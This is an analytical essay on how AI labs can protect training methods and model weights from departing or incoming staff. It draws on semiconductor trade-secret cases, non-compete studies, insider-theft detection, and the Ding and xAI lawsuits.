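Garden leave doesn't protect model weights, because someone who has copied the file can give it to another person to run the same day. It also doesn't stop a researcher from explaining an idea privately. And it does little to reduce the value of a researcher's judgment about which experiments to try, since that judgment should stay useful much longer than any particular technique.

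### Whether non-competes keep people in their jobs

A lab might hope that facing months at home would persuade people to stay. Two changes in American state law let economists test this.

In 1985 Michigan reformed its antitrust law and, apparently by accident, repealed its ban on enforcing non-competes. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patent records to track when inventors changed employers. It compared Michigan's inventors before and after the repeal with those in states that still didn't enforce non-competes, so that a nationwide change in the job market wouldn't distort the result. Job moves fell by about 8% in Michigan relative to the other states. The effect was stronger for inventors who specialised in a narrow field, as many AI researchers do.

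Hawaii, by contrast, banned non-competes in technology businesses in 2015. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, 2022) compared the state's technology workers with workers the ban didn't cover, and found that the ban increased job moves by 11% and the pay of new hires by 4%.

Both results suggest that non-competes keep some people in place, but the effect is small compared with the differences between companies. If OpenAI really loses 21% of its researchers a year, an 8% reduction in moves would bring that down to about 19%. Neither study measured leaks. Technology also changed much more slowly for the inventors in the Michigan study, so a year out of the field may deter an AI researcher more than it deterred a car engineer in the 1980s.

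Employers argue that non-competes make it safer to train people and share information with them. The Department for Business and Trade cites a 2019 study that linked average enforcement of non-competes to 14% more training in new skills than no enforcement. It also says that researchers disagree about the effect on innovation. Labs hire from their rivals as well as losing people to them, so non-competes across the industry could limit their own recruiting. California's AI companies have grown quickly without non-competes, although the state had other advantages.

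### What Samsung's engineers took to CXMT

The criminal cases over Samsung's 18nm memory process show that a non-compete can do little to keep staff from joining a competitor that is willing to pay enough. They also help distinguish what people can remember from what they have to copy.

CXMT began in 2016. Prosecutors say that around August that year, its head of development, who had led DRAM development at Samsung, drew up a plan called Project Hefei. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM* gives the alleged schedule: get Samsung's recipe by September, hire important Samsung engineers by October, finish development in July 2017 and make 10,000 wafers a month by August 2018.

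CXMT offered the Koreans at least twice their previous pay after tax. Prosecutors say that three members of a later development team received 1.5 to 3 billion won each (roughly US$1 million to $2 million) over four to six years, three to five times what Samsung paid. *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026), citing the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo, reported that some Korean staff joined under the name of a fertiliser company or travelled to Hefei through other cities. They presumably expected somebody to check where they had gone, and a non-compete is hard to enforce if the old employer doesn't know who the new one is.

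CXMT first tried to make 18nm chips from its engineers' collective memory. An engineer surnamed Jeon, who had spent 28 years at Samsung, testified that the company's early recipe was incomplete. Then an engineer surnamed Park joined, having allegedly copied Samsung's process by hand before leaving. CXMT quickly put together its own 615-step recipe and hardly changed the order of the steps afterwards. In 2018 it bought about 1.5 trillion won of equipment in a single order. Jeon told the court that nobody would take that risk without a recipe certain to work.

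Most of the other defendants say they didn't know that anyone had brought in the recipe illegally, and argue that former Samsung engineers pooled their memories and experience. This matters because employees may generally take their skills with them, but not a copied recipe. Prosecutors have strong evidence of copying, including the 98.2% match they found between the two companies' materials, according to VnExpress. Jeon's testimony is weaker evidence than it looks, because Jeon denied the charges throughout the first trial, was sentenced to seven years in April 2026, and confessed while appealing against the sentence.

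Investigators found the leak by chance while working on another case. In 2022 a former Samsung manager surnamed Kim, CXMT's first head of development, was implicated in a case about leaked thin-film deposition technology. When investigators searched a server, they found a slide file with photographs of Samsung's recipe. An appeal court sentenced Kim to six years in prison, but in February 2026 the Supreme Court sent the case back because the lower court had not ruled separately on obtaining, using and disclosing the secrets. Park is still in China, and Interpol has issued a notice for Park's arrest.

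CXMT did not mass-produce 18nm memory until 2023, even with the recipe and the engineers. Prosecutors estimate that Samsung lost 5 trillion won in sales in 2024, eight years after the alleged copying. If every engineer had waited a year before joining, CXMT would have started at most a year later, and the knowledge would still have been valuable. Garden leave should therefore suit AI methods better than chip recipes, because many AI methods lose most of their value within a year.

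Labs are also worse off because some of their secrets are easy to memorize. If the prosecution is right, even a group of experienced engineers couldn't rebuild the 600 steps from memory. But a single researcher can remember a training trick that takes three sentences to explain, and searching a server won't reveal that the researcher left with it.

CXMT also obtained know-how by openly hiring Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had run early memory development at Qimonda, a German company that went bankrupt in 2009. SemiAnalysis argues that Kuesters could tell CXMT which of Qimonda's designs to keep and how to move a memory cell from the laboratory into volume production. Neither the patents nor 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda documents contained that judgment. Trade secret law does little to prevent this kind of transfer, and it shouldn't do much more, because that would mean stopping experienced people from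 working.

### Asking other companies not to hire

In 2021, when 17.6% of its new employees left, TSMC wrote to important partners asking them to avoid hiring its staff. One of these partners was ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines. Industry insiders say ASML still tries not to take TSMC's engineers, according to Asia Economy's *TSMC Sends Official Letter Saying "Don't Poach Our People"*.

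Suppliers were an obvious target. An insider told the newspaper that many engineers leave TSMC after more than seven years, once they have repaid much of their mortgage, and accept lower pay at a supplier for easier hours. Chen Li-ming, the central figure in the 2nm case, had also moved from TSMC to a supplier.

It isn't clear that the letters helped. Turnover across the company fell from 6.8% in 2021 to 3.7% in 2023, but bonuses and dividends rose over the same period, and the newspaper attributes the drop to them.

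An American lab would take a serious legal risk by copying TSMC. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, including competition for workers. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over promises not to cold-call one another's employees. The companies settled without a fine, but their engineers also brought a class action. In 2015 a judge approved a $415 million settlement of that class action with Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel.

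Since 2016 the department has also warned that it may bring criminal charges over agreements not to hire, unless they are a necessary part of a genuine collaboration. A lab and its cloud host face this risk even though they sell different things, because they compete to hire the same engineers. A letter alone is not an agreement, but it could become one if the supplier sends a friendly reply or complies with it for a long time.

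A lab can protect its secrets without interfering with anyone's hiring. It can list the people at each supplier who may receive confidential information, and tell its staff that a former colleague isn't on the list unless the security team has added them. That rule would have made clear to TSMC's employees that they weren't allowed to give Chen Li-ming confidential information. They might have done it anyway, but they couldn't have thought of it as a favour to an old friend.

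### When someone resigns

The riskiest time is often before an employee resigns. In August 2026, Wang reported in *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets* (2026) that the Seoul High Court had upheld a prison sentence for a former SK hynix employee who leaked image-sensor technology while applying for jobs at Chinese companies, including Huawei's chip unit. The employee, who had worked at SK hynix's office in China, downloaded documents from an internal server and printed or photographed them, according to Evertiq's *Former SK hynix employee jailed for leaking information to Chinese firm* (2026). An exit check that only looks for files on a laptop would have missed the photographs.

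No chipmaker seems to publish its full exit procedure. The order below is a proposal based on these cases.

1. On the day of the resignation, remove the person's access to weights and to the compartments with the highest grade. Leave ordinary email and calendars alone, so that handing in notice doesn't feel like an arrest.
2. Save the access logs and a copy of the work laptop before anyone wipes it.
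3. Review at least the previous three months for bulk downloads, printing and documents outside the person's own field. Ask about anything odd before assuming the worst.
4. Cancel passwords, access keys and any AI agents that run under the person's account. An agent can go on working, and sending out results, after its owner has gone.
5. Hold an exit interview with the register open, and give the person a written list of what remains secret.
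6. Collect devices and ask for a signed statement that no copies remain on personal phones, cloud accounts or chatbot histories.
7. Start garden leave if the law allows it and the person knows something that will still matter in a few months.
8. When an entry on the list loses its value, tell the former employee that it no longer applies.

The exit interview works best when it covers specific entries. Suppose one of the two people who wrote the invented entry M-0417, the late-stage data schedule, is leaving for a competitor. The manager can explain that the researcher may tell anyone that labs change their data mix late in training, since that is public. The proportions, the starting point and the gradual change stay secret until the lab closes the entry. The researcher then knows what they can't share, which would be unclear from a general promise to "protect confidential information".

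The last step is unusual, but it makes the rest more believable, because people who are told to keep everything secret forever will decide for themselves which parts the lab is serious about.

Steps 1 and 4 protect weights. The others mainly concern training methods, and the lab should also assume that some of these will leak. It can ask which secrets the departing employee knew, how long a rival would need to use each one, and whether to bring forward the work that depends on them.

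### When hiring from a rival

A lab that recruits from competitors can end up with their secrets even if it doesn't want them. Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit had rules against this, but a court still fined it for not doing enough to enforce them. A careful lab therefore starts taking precautions at the interview.

Interviewers should ask about published work or set a fresh problem, and never ask how the candidate's current employer trains its models. If a candidate volunteers that information, the interviewer should stop them and make a note of it. Before making an offer, the lab should check the candidate's contract for a non-compete and notice period, and tell the candidate in writing to bring nothing from their current employer. The lab should also avoid choosing a competitor's result and then recruiting the people who know how to reproduce it, because that pattern is what makes CXMT's plan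 look so bad in court. A bonus for matching a rival's score within 90 days would look much the same.

On the first day, the new researcher should get a clean laptop and confirm that no files from their previous lab are in any personal account they will use for work. For the first few months, the lab can give them a different problem from the one they worked on before. For example, someone who tuned data mixtures could start by making finished models run faster. This wastes some of their expertise, but it is much cheaper than garden leave because they are doing useful work. As with garden leave, the period can be short if methods are changing quickly.

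When a new hire returns to their old subject, the team should record where each idea came from as the work proceeds, using the origin line in the register. Dated entries should also show what the lab knew before the person arrived. These records are useful in the lawsuits that sometimes follow such hires.

If a rival's document still turns up, nobody should read it to see whether it matters. The person who finds it should tell the legal team, which can isolate the file, preserve it as evidence and work out who opened it. Nobody should quietly delete it either. An employee of Tokyo Electron's unit who deleted the photographs received a suspended prison sentence.

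### Paying people to stay

Chipmakers rely heavily on pay to keep staff, which avoids most of the problems with restrictions. TSMC gives employees at its Taiwanese fabs cash bonuses every quarter, but pays their share of profits the following year to reward those who stay. It also covers 15% of the price when employees buy its shares, and more than 85% of them take part. Average pay and benefits rose from NT$3.57 million in 2024 to NT$4.33 million (about US$140,000) in 2025, while turnover fell by 0.6 percentage points. SK hynix has promised to share 10% of its operating profit with employees for ten years.

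The chip boom raised pay and gave employees other reasons to stay, so these figures don't show how much the higher pay reduced turnover. Jo also attributes the low turnover at SK hynix partly to expectations that the boom would last.

Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers who earn $1 million each, and 200 leave every year. Six months of garden leave for all 200 leavers would cost $100 million, enough to give every researcher a 10% rise instead. If the rise persuaded 50 of the 200 to stay, the lab would keep their work and have 50 fewer possible leaks, but the other 150 could start at a rival immediately. If only 20 of the leavers know anything worth protecting for six months, garden leave for those 20 would cost $10 million and be better value than the rise. A sensible lab in Britain would use both, while one in California has to put more of the money into pay.

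Companies usually encourage employees to stay by granting shares that they earn over several years. A lab can stop granting shares when someone leaves, but a clause that takes back earned shares if the person joins a competitor would probably count as a non-compete in California.

Pay also has limits as a way to keep staff. Some left DeepMind partly for the prospect of owning shares before a stock market listing, which a lab whose shares already trade publicly can't offer. Others left to do open-ended science, and DeepMind's stricter publication rules may have contributed to their decision.

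Pay can also affect how a court sees a leak. When the Seoul judges sentenced Jeon, they counted it as a mitigating factor that Samsung may not have adequately rewarded employees for keeping its secrets. This didn't excuse the crime, but it suggests that a company that asks employees for years of silence should be able to show what it gave them in return.

### Leavers who want to report a danger

Employees often raise safety concerns when they leave, because they no longer fear for their jobs. An exit procedure that frightens them can keep the public from learning about a danger. OpenAI's exit terms were a serious mistake. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report.

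American law already limits what a confidentiality agreement can forbid. The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. Employers that don't mention this in their confidentiality agreements can't recover extra damages or legal fees if they later sue that employee under the act. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, also protects certain safety staff at large developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, and requires those developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel.

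These protections leave gaps. A model can behave dangerously without anyone breaking the law, and neither statute clearly covers a researcher who goes to a journalist or an outside research group. Labs can fill some of these gaps by contract. The exit agreement could name two or three independent bodies to which former staff may take safety concerns. It could let staff describe what a model did but ask them to leave out the training method unless they can't explain the danger without it.

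The internal channel needs to be independent of the managers whose decisions people may want to report. At TSMC, the board's audit committee oversees the whistleblower procedure, which covers serious management, financial and ethical matters. The procedure received six reports in 2025, while a broader system for reporting irregular conduct received 122. A lab could give the same job to board members who don't run research or sales, and let people use the channel for at least a year after they leave.

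The exit interviewer should explain all this before discussing the register, and give the departing employee a written copy. No payment, share grant or reference should depend on a promise not to report. The security team will still need to investigate if someone takes a training pipeline and claims to be whistleblowing. It can judge the claim by what the person took and who received it, since reporting a dangerous model rarely requires the code a competitor would need to build one.

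## Detecting theft and going to court

A lab that adopts all these practices will still lose some secrets. It then has to find out what someone took and decide whether to go to court. Taking a file is much easier to detect than taking an idea. Chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea can take their evidence to prosecutors who treat such thefts as a threat to the nation. American AI companies have had mixed results in court.

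### How companies find insider theft

An access log records who opened a file, when and from which machine. It rarely reveals a theft by itself, because insiders mostly steal files they have permission to open. Monitoring software therefore compares each person's activity with that person's usual activity and with their colleagues' activity. If an engineer who normally opens 20 documents a day opens 400, the software alerts the security team.

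Most alerts are false alarms. Suppose a lab has 3,000 employees and the software wrongly flags 1% of them each week. That makes about 1,560 false alarms a year. If three employees steal something and the software catches them all, investigators face 520 false alarms for every thief. They can start with people who have just resigned or who can open the most sensitive entries in the register.

A patient thief may never trigger an alert. Google didn't notice when Linwei Ding, one of its software engineers, took more than 2,000 pages over about a year, an average of eight or nine per working day. According to his indictment, he pasted text from Google's files into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account.

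In December 2023, Google detected some of Ding's later uploads. He told an investigator that he had uploaded the files to keep a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted them. Google found the earlier uploads only after he resigned, when it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up and searched his full network history.

By then the main uploads were at least eight months old. A company that kept its logs for six months would have found none of these uploads, and the three-month exit review proposed in the previous section would have missed them too. A lab should therefore keep logs for several years and search all of them once it has a specific reason to suspect someone. It should also store the logs where employees can't delete them.

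Marked copies help a lab trace a leak. If a document has ten places where either of two wordings would do, the lab can make 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions and give each reader their own. A photograph of the screen preserves the wording, so the lab can use it to identify the account that opened the document, though not necessarily the person, who may have borrowed a login. The invented register entry M-0417 might have only four such places, but that would give 16 versions, enough for the eleven people who can open it. The marks disappear when someone retells the content in their own words.

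| Detection method | Copied file | Photograph or handwritten copy | Remembered idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access log | Shows who opened or moved it | Shows who opened the original | Shows only who had read about it |
| Alert on unusual activity | Often catches bulk copying; may miss slow copying | Catches it only if the person opened an unusual number of documents | Misses it |
| Marked copy | Identifies the source if the copy turns up | Works if the exact wording survives | Misses it |
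| Check before departure | Often finds uploads and storage devices | May find photographs on a device the lab can inspect | Misses it |

These methods work best for model weights, because it is hard to move a terabyte of data without making an unusual transfer. They work fairly well for training methods recorded in code or documents. They can't detect a researcher explaining an idea to colleagues at a new lab. The researcher's old lab may suspect a leak when the idea appears in a rival's paper, but the rival could have discovered it independently.

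### Three ways to respond

A company that finds suspicious copying can handle it internally, sue, or report it to the authorities. It can combine these, but each requires different proof.

| Response | What someone has to show | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Internal action | Enough to justify the step under the company's rules and employment law | Locked accounts, recovered devices, dismissal |
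| Civil suit | That the information was probably a trade secret and the defendant probably acquired, disclosed or used it improperly | Orders to return or stop using material; damages |
| Criminal complaint | Prosecutors must prove the theft and the thief's intent beyond reasonable doubt | Searches, prison, fines |

Internal action is the fastest option and should usually come first, since a lab can lock an account within minutes. But the lab can't search an employee's home or force them to tell the truth, and the statement Ding signed shows that a promise of deletion may be unreliable.

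*The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary on the xAI cases by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, lists what prosecutors must prove about a defendant's state of mind to get a conviction under the main US trade-secret theft statute. The defendant must have known that the information was proprietary, intended it to benefit someone other than the owner, and known that the owner would be harmed.

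Acquiring a secret and using it are separate acts in law. An engineer who improperly copies a training pipeline may have broken the law even if nobody ever runs it. To hold the engineer's new employer liable, the former employer generally has to show that the new one itself did something wrong, such as encouraging the theft or knowingly using the pipeline. The evidence of copying is on the victim's systems, but the evidence of use is usually on a competitor's.

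### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft in March 2024, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*. In February 2025 they expanded the charges to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. A jury in San Francisco convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026.

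The stolen files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. They were not model weights, and they were more like a chipmaker's knowledge of its machines than a short training trick. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

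Ding's lawyer distinguished taking the files from using them, telling the jury that he "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. That argument didn't defeat the theft charges, because prosecutors had to prove what Ding intended to do with the files, not that he had built anything with them.

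Intent mattered more for the espionage charges. The Justice Department had called the verdict the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI, but in August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts. He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood. The ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

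On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Each theft count carried a maximum sentence of ten years. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives the fine as $25,000, but either amount is tiny compared with the cost of an AI supercomputer.

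In October, after Ding was sentenced, the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding was appealing his conviction at the time, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### xAI against Xuechen Li

Xuechen Li was one of the first 20 or so engineers at Musk's xAI and had access to components across its technology stack. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that on 25 July 2025 he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled. That same day, he received the last of about $7 million from selling xAI shares. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI.

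On 1 August, Li signed an exit certificate confirming that he had searched for company documents and returned them. The certificate didn't prevent the alleged theft, but it gave xAI another contract to sue on. xAI also alleges that Li deleted his browser history and system logs, and renamed and compressed the files before uploading them.

Routine security reviews uncovered the copying after Li had left xAI, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology*. xAI says that at meetings in mid-August, with his lawyer present, Li admitted in a handwritten document that he had taken its secrets. If so, the company had unusually strong evidence that he had acquired them before it sued.

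xAI sued on 28 August and obtained a temporary restraining order on 2 September, 39 days after the alleged copying. Li's lawyers had conceded that there would be an order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). It required him to hand over devices and accounts, and barred him from any role at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its material. OpenAI withdrew its job offer.

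The criminal investigation complicated the suit. The day before xAI sued, FBI agents searched Li's home, car and hotel room and seized phones and computers. Li then invoked the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to give evidence against themselves. Judge Rita Lin ruled that he had to attend questioning but could refuse to answer individual questions. So if a lab reports a theft, the FBI may search for evidence, but the main witness in the lab's own lawsuit may then refuse to answer questions.

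The restraining order kept Li and the files away from a competitor, which is what a lab would want most urgently. But it also had a drawback for xAI. Beck Reed Riden points out that because Li never started at OpenAI, xAI could not argue that OpenAI had used the files he allegedly took. A lab should still seek such an order, since preventing use is better than proving it later.

### xAI against OpenAI

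xAI sued OpenAI separately in September 2025. It alleged that eight engineers and executives had left for OpenAI in quick succession, and that two of them, Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had taken source code and other confidential material. OpenAI replied that Fraiture had deleted anything he downloaded before joining, and that Li had never worked there.

Part of xAI's case was that an OpenAI recruiter exchanged encrypted messages with Li during the period when he allegedly downloaded the code. The recruiter also replied "nw!" to a message from Li, whose contents are unknown, around the time of one download. In January 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) considered this insufficient to suggest that OpenAI had encouraged a theft.

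In February the judge dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI but let xAI amend its complaint, according to Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026). xAI asked for six more months to gather evidence. The judge refused, saying the company should have investigated before suing, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reported.

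xAI's next complaint concentrated on a presentation that Li had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. Li had worked on reinforcement learning for xAI's Grok 4 model. xAI said that his slides covered its training recipes, which methods had worked best and what problems it had met, and that the first page carried the words "confidential material". It argued that OpenAI's engineers, as specialists in the same field, must have recognised the secrets.

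On 15 June 2026 the judge dismissed the case without leave to amend. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* gives these reasons:

- Asking candidates about past work is a routine part of hiring, and xAI identified nothing to suggest that OpenAI had asked for secret methods.
- xAI didn't show how detailed the talk or the slides were, so the engineers might not have known that they were hearing trade secrets.
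- The label might have gone unseen, or the engineers might have thought it referred to Li's agreement to keep the recruitment itself confidential.
- Even if OpenAI had known, xAI alleged only that it had passively received the information. Federal law requires active conduct to acquire a secret, and merely possessing one isn't misappropriation.

The court found that xAI's allegations, even if true, didn't plausibly connect OpenAI to a theft. It did not rule out that Li had shared xAI's secrets or that OpenAI had used some of them.

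The judge contrasted xAI's slides with a document in an earlier case that bore the name of the biotechnology company Genentech and was marked "Confidential" and "Internal Only". A lab should put its own name and a specific warning on every page of a sensitive document, so that a competitor who receives it can't easily claim to have misunderstood. Labels don't protect what is said in conversation. Even after this ruling, a lab would be unwise to ask candidates about a rival's methods, because a plaintiff with a recording or a clearer email might get much further than xAI did.

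### Why use is hard to prove

A company suing over a physical product can draw on more kinds of evidence than one suing over a training method, which has no parts to compare. In a hardware case such as Apple's July 2026 suit against OpenAI, the plaintiff can look for drawings, prototypes or parts orders that match its own.

Chipmaking falls in between. A whole process can leave a recognisable pattern on the finished chip, even if a single step may leave no mark. After the senior TSMC researcher Liang Mong-song moved to Samsung, TSMC had experts compare the two companies' chips. Taiwan's CommonWealth Magazine reported in 2015 that Samsung's chips had become more like TSMC's with each generation, even in the shapes of tiny structures inside the transistors. The resemblance was circumstantial evidence, since engineers solving the same problem may reach similar designs.

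A fab also has to buy machines, and CXMT's huge equipment order helped Korean prosecutors argue that the company was following a proven recipe. But an AI lab that steals a better way to mix training data can use it on the computers it already has.

Software cases show what a lab might look for instead. The Chinese self-driving company AllRide demonstrated advanced abilities ten weeks after an employee left WeRide. WeRide's expert said AllRide could not have developed them independently in that time, and the judge granted a preliminary injunction in 2019. In another case, the design software company Autodesk pointed out that a competitor's program had the same peculiar bugs as its own.

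A rival's fast progress is weaker evidence of theft in AI than in chipmaking, because labs often release much better models within months without stealing anything. Copied mistakes could be more useful evidence. A lab can train its model to give an odd answer to a secret prompt, and try the prompt on a rival model it suspects is a copy. The same answer would be good evidence that someone had taken the weights, though further training could erase it. The test wouldn't detect a stolen training method, because the thief would use the method to train a different model, which wouldn't have learned the odd answer.

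Beck Reed Riden also blames the opacity of AI models, noting that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they don't fully understand how their models work. This opacity makes a model's answers poor evidence of how a company trained it. But a plaintiff doesn't need to understand the model if it can read the rival's training code, experiment records and messages. The obstacle is reaching discovery, which xAI never did.

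### What the chipmakers' governments add

Taiwan and South Korea have laws written for the theft of strategic technology. Taiwan's National Security Act includes an offence that requires no link to a foreign government. US prosecutors had to connect Ding to China's government to prove espionage, and failed. If American law had an offence like Taiwan's, his plans for a start-up in China would probably have been enough.

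South Korea has moved in the same direction. Under an amendment that took effect in July 2025, prosecutors no longer have to prove that someone took a protected technology in order to use it abroad, only that the person knew it would be used there. The maximum fine for leaking a national core technology rose from 1.5 billion to 6.5 billion won (over US$4 million).

Sentences have been much longer too. Chen Li-ming, the central figure in the Tokyo Electron case, received ten years, and a Seoul court gave Jeon, one of the engineers in the CXMT case, seven. The facts differ too much to attribute the whole gap to the law, since Chen passed secrets to a working supplier while Ding's start-up had built little. Taiwan's courts were also quicker, taking just over a year from TSMC's complaint to the Supreme Court's ruling, while Ding's case took two and a half years from indictment to sentence.

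An American lab can ask the FBI for help, but it can't enact a law like Taiwan's and might not want one. If such a law covered a wide range of training methods, a researcher who took a job in London could face a criminal investigation over an idea that another lab was about to publish. A narrower law on stolen weights would be easier to justify, because a terabyte file is hard to take by accident.

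### What the official counts leave out

South Korea's National Office of Investigation, part of the police, counted 9 cases of technology leaking abroad in 2021, 12 in 2022, 22 in 2023 and 27 in 2024. Of the 2024 cases, 20 involved China and 7 concerned semiconductors.

Nobody knows what share of thefts is detected, so a tripling of detected cases in three years doesn't show that theft tripled. The 27 cases detected in 2024 would mean 54 thefts if the police found half of them, or 270 if they found a tenth. The increase could also come from more investigators, more complaints by companies or wider laws. The year of a case may also be much later than the year of the theft. Investigators found the alleged copying of Samsung's recipe by chance, about six years after it happened.

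Detected thieves are also unrepresentative, because they tend to have left files, photographs or payments behind. Someone who memorised the important part, or who copied slowly and never attracted suspicion, doesn't appear in the figures. The counts are therefore almost useless for estimating how much theft succeeds, especially theft of ideas, and a lab that has caught nobody can't assume that nothing was stolen.

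A lab can estimate how often it would catch some kinds of theft by staging them. It could ask trusted employees to copy 20 harmless decoy files by different routes, without warning the security team. If the team caught 12, the estimated detection rate would be 60%, though with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be between about 36% and 81%. Real thieves may be more careful than these employees, and the test can't cover ideas that people remember, but the lab would still learn more from it than from a count of past cases.

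### Deterrence and its limits

Prosecutions probably deter some employees. A well-paid engineer in California has a lot to lose from an FBI search, even if the sentence is short. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. That gives labs a reason to spend money on logs and reviews, and to tell staff about them. The chance of getting caught is close to zero for taking ideas in memory, so deterrence is weakest there.

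Thieves abroad have less to fear from prosecution. Park, who allegedly copied Samsung's recipe for CXMT, is still in China. In 2018 US prosecutors charged the Chinese memory maker Fujian Jinhua over the alleged theft of Micron's trade secrets. Jinhua's Taiwanese partner, UMC, pleaded guilty and paid a $60 million fine, but a judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024.

Export controls hurt Jinhua much sooner. In 2018 the US government cut it off from the American machines it needed to make chips. Such a measure would help a lab less, because a foreign thief may already have enough computers to run stolen weights, or be able to rent enough.

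Sanctions are a newer option. In February 2026 the United States imposed sanctions for the first time under a 2022 law against intellectual property theft, according to Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*. The law firm notes that lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when the thief or the beneficiary is overseas. Sanctions can make it harder for a foreign company to raise money or buy equipment, but the company will still know the stolen method.

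Courts face the same difficulty with any copied secret. If a stolen method saved a rival $100 million and a court awarded that sum three years later, the rival would still have had the method when it mattered. An order to stop using it would be hard to enforce without regular access to the rival's code. A court could also order the rival to withdraw a model trained with the method, which would hurt far more, but the victim would first have to prove that the rival had used it. Legal action is most valuable in the first few weeks, when an order like the one against Li may keep the files from spreading.

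A company can also sue to slow a competitor or frighten its own staff. OpenAI (2025) told the court that xAI's suit was the latest in a series of meritless cases by Musk, and later called the request for six more months an attempt to "bully" former employees. OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so. xAI's suit against Li was far from baseless, since it rested on an alleged written confession. The suit against OpenAI was much weaker, and OpenAI objected that it also named former xAI employees whom nobody accused of taking anything.

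American courts can order a plaintiff who brings a trade secret claim in bad faith to pay the defendant's legal fees, but they seldom do. Most courts require both that the claim had no reasonable basis and that the plaintiff had an improper motive, so a weak case brought in the honest hope of finding evidence doesn't count as bad faith. Wealthy companies can therefore sue at little risk, while an individual researcher may struggle to pay for a defence.

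California gives employees who change jobs some protection by rejecting "inevitable disclosure", the theory that a court can act against someone because their new job is so similar to their old one that they are bound to use their former employer's secrets. Its courts regard this as equivalent to a non-compete. Rejecting the theory leaves labs without a remedy for many leaks of ideas, but accepting it would let a lab sue a researcher for doing the same job well at another company.

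A lab that wants its staff to trust it should sue only people it has evidence against, and only after asking them to return the files. It should add the new employer to the suit only when it can show what that employer did. If a former employee has reported a danger to a regulator or an outside research group, someone independent of management should review the evidence before the lab sues.
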